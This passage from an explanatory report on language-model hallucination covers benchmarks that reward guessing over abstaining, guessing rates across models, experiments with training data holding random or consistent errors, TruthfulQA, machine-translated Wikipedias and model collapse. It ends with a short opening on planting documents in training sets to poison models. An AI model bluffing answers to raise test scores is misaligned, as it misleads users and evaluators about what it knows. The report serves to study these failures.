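OpenAI argues that a small model can recognize its limits more easily. A model that has learned no Maori can decline a question in Maori, while one that has learned some has to estimate how confident it should be in its answer. This is true in principle, but gpt-oss-20b shows that a small model may guess anyway. The comparison also doesn't show which part of GPT-5-mini's training taught it to abstain.

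### Tests that reward guessing

Developers have a reason to leave models guessing, since abstaining never raises the score on a test that counts only right answers. In the same paper as the theorem on one-off facts, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills from four public leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response with some factual errors earns 5 or 6.

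Developers use such scores to choose between training datasets, methods and versions of a model. A change that makes a model abstain more will often lower its score, as it did for phi-4, so a developer who cares about rankings may reject the change. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that extra hallucination tests will help much while the main tests reward guessing. This plausibly explains why guessing persists, but they did not show that any particular developer rejected an improvement for this reason, and Microsoft accepted phi-4's lower score.

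### Open rubrics

The old remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose a further step, the open rubric, in which the question itself states how the test scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right should answer only if

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L/(1 + L).

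With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%.

The stated penalty matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill somebody. Without it, a model has no indication of how much caution the examiner wants.

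School examinations have long given more credit for a blank than for a wrong answer. In the American AMC mathematics contests, a right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing. Each question has five options, so a blind guess earns 1.2 points on average, less than a blank. When Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on the November 2024 contests, they included these rules in the prompt. This made the evaluation an open-rubric test, although the term did not exist yet.

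In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple protection against hallucination. In this method, the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree.

The table shows each result without the check and then with it. The share of wrong answers follows from the paper's scores, because a score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

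| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score, told there is no penalty | Score, told the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

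On the ordinary test, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so using it would be a disadvantage in an accuracy ranking. When the rules were stated, the check improved every score, including those with penalties of 3 and 9.

When errors carry no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers. A developer could do the same on an ordinary accuracy test, which makes the improvement without a penalty less impressive than it looks. The advantage of the open rubric is that the model can abstain when errors are penalized and guess when they aren't, without losing points either way.

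Even when told the rules, the models were badly overconfident. They abstained more as the penalty rose in all but one comparison, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

The models' knowledge did not predict how readily they guessed on the plain questions. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate, guessed on about 97% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, while Claude Opus 4.5, the least accurate, guessed on about 48%.

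Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A model might therefore learn to be careful on tests that state their scoring rules and keep guessing elsewhere. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained also has no category for an answer such as "I would guess 1906", which may be the most useful one. The experiment measured developers' incentives, and nobody trained a model with open rubrics to see whether it became more reliable in ordinary use.

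### Guessing rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers, in November 2025. A program generated its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that abstains on everything scores zero. At launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

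In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The table gives guessing rates from that autumn. Effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
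| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Not given | 8% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives those for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, Gemini 4 Argon and LFM3-1.7B. The firm reported the other two figures in late October. The settings differ, and Gemini 4 Carbon's two rates suggest that more reasoning can go with more guessing, but only a very large effect of that kind would explain the gap between 59% and 4%.

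GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and had a main score of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong, which puts its guessing rate at roughly 57%. Its error rate is fairly low because it has learned so much that it has few questions left to guess on.

LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, also gives few false answers, because it usually abstains when it doesn't know. With a guessing rate of 8%, it cannot have answered more than 8% of the questions wrongly, so it gave fewer false answers than the most knowledgeable model on the list. On the earlier version of the test, the one-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%. These are extreme cases and don't prove that small models usually abstain more. Such models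 probably answer very few of the questions correctly, so a user gets little information from them, true or false.

Developers can also reduce guessing without teaching a model many more facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a guessing rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly.

Leaderboards now give developers some reason to make such changes. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and a low guessing rate at 5%.

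## Training text with deliberate errors and junk

Abstaining reduces false answers when a model doesn't know something, but not when it has learned a false statement as true. The web contains many such statements, along with a lot of text that teaches a model nothing useful. The effects of both on a large model are hard to determine because nobody has checked every statement in its training data. Researchers have therefore built small artificial datasets in which they chose every error and every useless sentence.

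### Mathematics problems with right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which comes to 2x + 15. In one version of the dataset, a program made a random error in a single step of each wrong solution, so the wrong answer here might be 2x + 11, and the next problem would contain an unrelated error. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed one false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

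After training, Krestnikov measured how each model divided its probability between right and wrong solutions:

share = P(right solution) / (P(right solution) + P(all possible wrong solutions))

He could calculate this because the program that made the errors can also list every error it might have made. Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that reproduced their frequencies would score 50%. A score above 50% means training favoured the right solutions.

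With random errors, the largest of these models, which had 86 million parameters, assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right solution. With one false rule, the figure was between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes, which shows no preference for truth or falsehood. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to a difference in length between the right and wrong solutions. The 43.5% figure rose to 49.3% when the model processed text in larger pieces instead of single characters.

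The three smaller models scored only 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% with random errors, partly because a model that can't do the algebra also scores below 50%. On a related dataset with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned only 64% of the probability to the right answers, while one with 86 million assigned them 99.7%. Much larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored between 54% and 57% with random errors and very close to 50% with a false rule. The preference for truth is therefore modest, and it did not grow with model size over this range.

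The kind of error made a bigger difference when the models with 86 million parameters generated their own solutions. Those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, and those trained with a false rule solved 35.5%. Part of this gap arises because random errors spread the probability over many wrong solutions. If the right solution has half of the probability and five wrong ones share the other half, the right one is the most likely output, even though it is no more likely than the wrong ones combined. A user sees only the solution the model outputs, so scattered errors may do less harm in practice than a score of 59% suggests.

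A model also readily favors a false rule once it is more common than the true one. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the true one in 72% of cases. When 80% followed it, that rose to 90% of cases. Random errors had much less effect. Even when each problem had four wrong solutions for every right one, the largest model gave the right solution 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency alone. In translation, too, the damage from wrong sentence pairs depended on how they repeated.

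### Why compression no longer explains the result

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Krestnikov explained these results in terms of compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it by giving short codes to likely text, and pretraining minimises the length of these codes, −log p(x). Random errors are hard to compress because the model has to memorise each one separately, while a consistent false rule takes up about as little space as a true one. Krestnikov proposed that training favours whatever compresses best, which is the truth only when the errors are inconsistent. If so, models should favour the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated.

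An experiment with several competing false rules seemed to confirm this, but the result depended on the measure. Krestnikov first compared each right solution with one wrong solution and counted how often the model gave the right one a higher probability. This figure rose from 46.6% with one false rule to 88.3% with ten. A model trained on ten false rules spreads its probability over many wrong solutions, so the right one is easily more probable than any single wrong one. When Krestnikov later added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions, the rise disappeared.

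| False rules | Right solution beats one wrong solution | Right solution's share against all wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

These models had only 3.5 million parameters, so their shares are probably low. A test with 86 million parameters is more convincing. When the false rule had 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, the right answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. More constants take more space to store, so the compression explanation predicts that the share should rise, but it doesn't. Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the falsehood. He still offers compression as an interpretation, but says his experiments do not measure it.

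The 55.6% is also an exception to the main result. A false rule with one constant is consistent, yet models of every size gave the right answer more than half of the probability, and as much as 63.0% at 12 million parameters. Models can give some consistent errors as much probability as the truth, but evidently not all of them. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule make the difference.

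Predictability now looks like a better explanation than compression. In a further test, the false answer to a multiplication was the true product plus one of ten fixed numbers. At 474 million parameters, the right answer's share of the probability was 54.9% when the errors were random, but 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined which number to add, a pattern the model could partly learn. The right answer was still more probable than the rule's wrong answer, with about 65% of the probability the two shared, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the model had come to favour the false rule. The remaining probability went to other wrong answers, possibly because the model had become less confident in its arithmetic.

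The evidence, mostly from formal mathematics, suggests that developers cleaning training data should worry most about errors that agree with one another, such as popular myths or deliberately planted text. Krestnikov found a similar pattern in Wikipedia paragraphs. After he replaced names with the same false names throughout the training text, models gave the true paragraph a higher probability than the false one only 46–49% of the time.

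### Common misconceptions and TruthfulQA

Common misconceptions are consistent errors, since many people state them in much the same way. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) presents 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

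Lin and colleagues reasoned that a larger model should make fewer errors from ignorance, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). But they thought it might repeat more superstitions, because it learns its training text better. At the time, larger models did worse on these questions. The table shows GPT-3's results. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is true but uninformative.

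| Parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 12.6% | 68.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.4% |
| 175 billion | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |

The overall share of true answers fell from 37.0% to 20.4%, but true answers that were also informative became slightly more common. The larger models gave more false answers because they gave far fewer evasive or irrelevant answers. As with guessing and abstaining, a model could look more truthful simply because it gave the user less information.

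The questions were also biased against the largest model. Lin and colleagues chose 437 of them after discarding candidates that it consistently answered correctly. This can't explain the whole trend, because true answers also fell in another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, from 43.6% to 26.8% as size increased. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception, larger models did better than smaller ones. This is good evidence that the misconceptions caused the trend, and not the style of the questions.

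The false answers showed little sign of deception. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest model's true answers from 20% to 58%, but answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. The prompt mostly made the answers more evasive and drew out little knowledge that the model might have been withholding.

The finding that larger models are less truthful no longer holds. An appendix that Lin and colleagues added later includes three newer families of models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, in which truthfulness rose with size among the largest models. Anthropic had trained its models to behave as if they had read a prompt asking for honest answers, and without that training they showed the old trend. In January 2025 the test's creators reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the trend no longer held even for models that had only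 been pretrained, although they were unsure whether this applied to answers in the models' own words. Pretrained models still scored well below chatbots of similar general ability, so later training probably accounts for much of the improvement. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance.

High scores on TruthfulQA have become harder to interpret, mainly because the questions have been public since 2021 and may be in newer models' training data. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) mentions evidence that this has happened. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), researchers deliberately trained models on the test questions, and intensive training raised their scores by between 33 and 54 percentage points. A less serious problem is that several wrong options in the old multiple-choice version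 often paraphrased each other, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The test's creators found very similar results with a new version that has only two options per question, which suggests that models had not exploited this much.

### Useful facts among junk

Text can also harm a model without being false. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store and how much that number falls when most of its training text is useless. They generated biographies of invented people, each listing a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained models on them from scratch.

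They measured stored knowledge in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities (12 months × 28 days × 200 years), which is about 16 bits, since 2^16 is 65,536. A whole biography, apart from the name, contains about 47.6 bits. The place of work adds no bits because it follows from the employer.

Models of many sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold roughly four million of these biographies. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

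Allen-Zhu and Li then built a dataset that was one eighth useful biographies and seven eighths junk. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that most never appeared during training and the model could learn almost nothing about any of them. The researchers trained for eight times as long, so the useful facts still appeared as often as before. The table compares each result with what a model stored after training on the useful facts 100 times without junk.

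| Junk (seven eighths of the text) | Times the model met each useful fact | Reduction in useful facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | Up to 20-fold |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3-fold |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | 100 | None |
| 100 million people, with a label on useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
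| 100 million people, with a label on useful text | 300 | None |

In the worst case, a model trained with junk stored 95% fewer useful facts than one trained without it, even though both were trained on those facts equally often. Longer training recovered most of the loss. But showing the model each useful fact 1,000 times among the junk took 80 times as much training as the junk-free model had received, and the model still stored fewer facts than the junk-free one.

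The theory of one-off facts concerned errors about the rare facts themselves. Here, facts too rare to learn also stopped the model from learning others it was trained on 100 times. A developer who adds text about a huge number of rarely mentioned people to a dataset could make a model worse at answering questions about everybody else.

Highly repetitive junk did no harm, probably because 1,000 biographies contain only about 48,000 bits, which take up very little of a model with millions of parameters. Once the model has learned them, it predicts each repeat almost perfectly, so pretraining barely changes its parameters. When the junk describes 100 million people, almost every biography is new to the model, so its parameters keep changing to fit details that will never come up again.

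The label was a special symbol at the start of every useful biography, similar to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia article. The people described after the symbol kept reappearing, so storing their details improved the model's later predictions, while storing details from unlabelled text did not. The model could therefore learn which text was worth memorising without being told that the symbol marked good text. Labelling sources this way doesn't require anyone to judge which ones are good. But it depends on some sources repeating their facts more often than others, so a model could also learn to memorise false claims from a website that endlessly repeats them.

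The experiment measured what the models stored, not how often they gave false answers. A twentyfold loss is probably an extreme case, because junk on the web is more varied than a list of random biographies and some of it is repetitive.

### Web addresses as labels

Most developers already have the web address of each page in their training data, which can serve as a label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's site name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

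That average covers ten tests, mostly of general knowledge and common sense. One was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, on which the results were mixed.

| Parameters | TruthfulQA score, ordinary training | TruthfulQA score, with site names |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 35.2 | 35.0 |

At 1.6 billion parameters, site names also raised the score with two other training datasets, by 2.2 and 7.5 points. But the score fell at the other three model sizes, and Gao and colleagues trained only one model for each setting. The site names clearly made training more efficient, but there is no good evidence that they made the models more truthful.

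The TruthfulQA scores were also odd in other comparisons. A model that saw site names throughout training, without the final 10% of plain text, scored 41.0, the highest of the 1.6-billion-parameter models in that comparison, but its average over all ten tests fell from 55.7 to 50.3. The ordinary model's TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 to 35.2 as its training data grew from 16 to 160 billion tokens, even though its average rose by 7 points. A longer run on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8. So for small pretrained models, more text did not reliably produce more truthful answers, and a higher TruthfulQA score did not always mean a better model.

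When Gao and colleagues replaced each site name with a random string of characters, the average score was exactly the same. The labels helped because they identified which pages came from the same site, not because they indicated which sites had a good reputation. This fits the explanation from the biography experiment.

A user can also put a site name in front of a question. Adding the name of a real trivia site raised one model's score on common-sense questions from 54.7 to 60.9, while the name of an imageboard known for offensive content lowered it slightly. On TruthfulQA, the name of an invented fact-checking site raised the labelled model's score by 1.6 points and the ordinary model's by 1.9, so the gain did not depend on training with labels.

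Later work has mostly compared how much training different labels save. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that adding full web addresses let a model reach the same performance with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, while rough labels for quality or topic had no such effect. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then showed that quality scores save as much training as addresses if they have about ten times as many levels as those rough labels. A program assigned the scores by rating how educational each page was, not how accurate it was. None of the study's nine tests measured truthfulness.

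Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments with artificial languages in which models trained with labels did worse than models trained without them when the prompt was short, but better when it was longer. A model that has relied on labels gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words.

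A model may also learn something about reliability without any labels. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a very simple model whose training text tended to group true statements together and false statements together. The model developed an internal signal that separated true from false because this helped it predict what came next. Krestnikov's main experiment lacked this cue, since every problem came with one right and one wrong solution and nothing else marked which was which. Web text probably contains the cue in an imperfect form, since a careful article can repeat a myth among many accurate statements.

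## Machine-translated Wikipedias and training on model output

Developers can tell from a web address which site a page came from, but not who or what wrote it. This matters even on Wikipedia, which developers usually treat as one of their better sources. Someone can paste in an article from a translation program without being able to read the result, and it will look much like one written by a fluent speaker.

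### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

About 57,000 people speak Greenlandic. When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, he found it full of machine-translated text and deleted almost everything, as Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (September 2025).

On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation programs had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator kept deleting such text, but there was no community to sustain the edition. Any remaining articles were to move to the Incubator, where volunteers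 can work on them.

Other small editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias told MIT Technology Review that 40–60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences were partly machine-made. These are rough estimates, and a machine-made passage can be correct. But no fluent speaker has checked the uncorrected translations, so a developer who collects them can't tell which ones are correct.

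### From a bad page to the next translator

Wikipedia is a small part of the English text online, but it can be the largest source of text in a small language. Suppose it supplies half of the text a developer can find in such a language, and half of that Wikipedia text is raw machine translation. Then at least a quarter of the training text is machine-made. The same number of bad pages would hardly matter in English. A small language also has few readers to notice and correct errors. If a model learns from these pages, its own bad translations may end up on Wikipedia too, where later models can learn from them.

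Parts of this loop are well documented. Machine translation fills some Wikipedia editions, and developers train models on Wikipedia, which was one of the five datasets behind GPT-3. Raunak and colleagues showed by experiment that training a translation model on wrong sentence pairs makes it hallucinate. Krestnikov's results suggest that a translation program's errors could be especially harmful because the program can repeat the same mistake on every page.

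The bad pages may have made later models worse at Greenlandic or Inuktitut, but this is an inference. Developers don't publish precise lists of their training data, and a model might translate these languages badly only because it has seen so little of them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train the same model with and without the machine-made pages and compare the translations.

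### How rare items disappear

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. It can happen even if no single model makes a serious mistake, because every generation learns from a limited sample.

Take a language model that perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If the text has N items and a certain word appears once, the model gives that word a probability of 1/N. A developer then generates N new items and trains the next model on those alone. The chance that the word is missing from the new text is

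(1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% when N is large.

If the word is missing, the next model never learns it and cannot pass it on. If it happens to appear twice, it is less likely to disappear in the next round, but the developer draws a new sample every time, so it can still disappear later. Common words also vary in frequency but very rarely drop to zero. The table gives the chance that an item has disappeared.

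| Copies in the original text | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost zero | Almost zero | Almost zero |

An item with one copy has about an even chance of lasting two generations. With ten copies it has an even chance of lasting almost 30, and with a hundred copies almost 300. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also finds that, in simple models of this kind, the time before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the original text.

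The singletons discussed earlier therefore disappear first. For a small language, they might be unusual word endings, place names or anything else that appears in only one article.

Unlike in this example, real language models can produce word combinations that were not in their training text, so some of what disappears may come back, along with new errors. Developers also often set them to favour likely words, which removes rare words faster than chance alone would.

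### The collapse experiment and the reply to it

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On real Wikipedia text, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Later generations that trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the decline was minor.

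In the best-known example, successive models continued a passage about medieval church architecture. The early models wrote more or less relevant text about buildings, but by the ninth generation the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. This resembles the hallucinations in translation.

Developers seldom replace all their human text with a model's output, though, and old web pages do not vanish when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of small language models, with about 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models became steadily worse at predicting real test stories when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but not when the generated stories were added to the originals.

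They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, the fitting of straight-line relationships to noisy data. Let E be the error of a model trained on the original data. After n generations,

error with replacement = n × E

error with accumulation ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original with replacement and at most about 1.55 times with accumulation. With replacement, each generation passes on all the errors of the previous one and adds its own, whereas with accumulation the second batch is only half of the data, the third a third, and so on. Random errors in the third batch therefore shift the result by only a third as much and add a ninth as much squared error.

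This is a good answer to the claim that machine-written text on the web must ruin future models, but it has limits. The dataset in these experiments keeps growing, so each generation takes more compute to train. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the first dataset prevents collapse, whether people or models wrote it. Accumulation also keeps every error in that dataset.

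Keeping the original data helps only if there is a reasonable amount of it and it is good, which matters most for Greenlandic. An edition that consisted of machine translation almost from the start has little human text to keep, and accumulating its pages would preserve the nonsense in them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now disagree more about whether realistic conditions would cause model collapse than about whether it can happen. *Position* (2025), a critical review, identifies eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. Some studies use the term for error that grows without limit, and others only for the disappearance of rare items. The review concludes that several of the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data. That seems right for large languages, but a gradual loss of rare items would be easy to miss in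 an average score.

Models trained on web text learn from other models' output as well as their own. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found that this can help a model by exposing it to concepts missing from its own training data, but can also make models perform more alike. For example, a translation model might learn Inuktitut words from another company's model, along with that model's mistakes.

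Other work looks for remedies. *ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes changing the training formula so that a model learns less from words it already predicts with great confidence, since those are overrepresented in generated text. This delays collapse but does not restore anything already lost. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (November 2026) uses the calibration of one generation to predict the loss of rare kinds of output, which could warn developers before they train the next. *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes* (November 2026) shows mathematically that bell curves fitted repeatedly to samples can avoid collapse, but only if a certain condition holds.

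In nearly all of these studies, a program trains each model directly on the previous model's output. *Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts this with text in society, where people or institutions select what persists before it becomes training data. Selection can matter a great deal, as with phi-4, whose developers chose and filtered its synthetic training text. There is hardly any selection on a Wikipedia with almost no fluent editors.

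### How much machine text is in English Wikipedia?

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) estimates how much language models have changed English Wikipedia. Detectors of machine-written text are unreliable on single articles, so the researchers tracked the frequencies of common words across categories, such as biology and philosophy, from 2018 to 2025.

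The researchers first asked GPT-4o-mini to revise a set of high-quality articles and measured how much the frequency of each word changed. Then they checked how far real articles had moved in the same direction. For example, a word might normally appear 100 times per million words, but 200 times per million in the model's revisions. If real articles now use it 101 times per million, they have moved 1% of the way. The researchers combined many such words and subtracted the trend from before 2023.

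The estimate was about 1% in some categories, far below the estimates for the African-language editions, although the two figures measure different things. Machine translation can leave a whole article unreadable, while the 1% means a slight shift in vocabulary, as if a model had revised one article in a hundred. The estimate depends on which words are counted, and people may also have started using words such as "crucial" and "additionally" more often on their own. The data end in January 2025, so the share may well have grown since.

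Huang and colleagues then simulated what could happen if the share became large. Many translation tests pair Wikipedia sentences with human reference translations. When the researchers replaced those references with GPT-4o-mini's translations, most models' scores rose. In French, the ranking of two models reversed.

| Translation model | BLEU with the original references | BLEU with GPT-4o-mini's references |
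|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 88.39 | 89.40 |
| Facebook-NLLB | 87.04 | 96.75 |

These scores are much higher than translation systems normally get, so the reversal is more informative than the levels. It suggests that the harm from training on machine text could go undetected. If the test contains the same kind of text as the training data, a translator that has learned to imitate another program's output will look better than it is.

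Another simulation used news articles from Wikinews, a sister project of Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions about the articles. Several models, including GPT-4o-mini, then answered the questions using either the original articles or machine-revised versions. Revisions by GPT-4o-mini made little difference, while revisions by Gemini 1.5 Flash clearly lowered accuracy. In one original article, President Macron of France questioned how Ukraine was expected to protect Kharkiv. A revised version mentioned Macron and the United Kingdom together in a vaguer sentence, and a model then answered "the United Kingdom" instead of "France".

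That revision could cause a wrong answer without containing a false fact, because the rewriting had made it less clear who did what. Revisions by the newer Gemini 3 caused less damage, so better models may reduce this problem. However, the experiment tested only the effect of articles that a model reads while answering, not the effect of training on them.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI translation in 2026

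Each language edition makes its own rules. In February 2026 the German edition voted 208 to 108 to ban text written or edited with language models, but allowed AI translations from other editions if somebody checks them fully (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*). In March the English edition prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Its earlier rule had covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

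The English edition also makes an exception for translation. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, an editor must know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate, remove any hallucinations, and check that the sources support the text. Editors may put raw translations in a draft but must label them as needing review. The label gives readers and developers some record of where the text came from.

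Translations from the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI, showed the need for source checks. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that the editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the first few translations listed and found that some had swapped sources or gained sentences without any source. An article on the 1879 French Senate election contained paragraphs based on unrelated material. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book that doesn't mention the family.

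These errors occurred between languages with plenty of text, so scarce training data can't be the main cause. Hurried checking probably contributed. A job advertisement offered translators $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media there was no fixed quota and that some of the bad cases involved unusually fast work. Editors let the project continue but decided to block any of its translators who, after four warnings in six months, again added text that its sources did not support. The association added a check by a second language model, which Zimmermann said would not replace human review.

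Since October 2026, all language editions have also had a tool that warns users when they paste text containing hidden metadata from a major chatbot. The tool does not detect translations without that metadata, and it does not check whether the text is correct. Checking a translation still requires someone who reads both languages, and the Greenlandic edition had only one active administrator with academic expertise in Greenlandic.

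## Planted documents in large training sets

The people who pasted bad translations into the Greenlandic Wikipedia were probably not trying to change language models' output, but other people plant text in training data for that purpose. This is called data poisoning. Developers collect much of their text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can attempt it.

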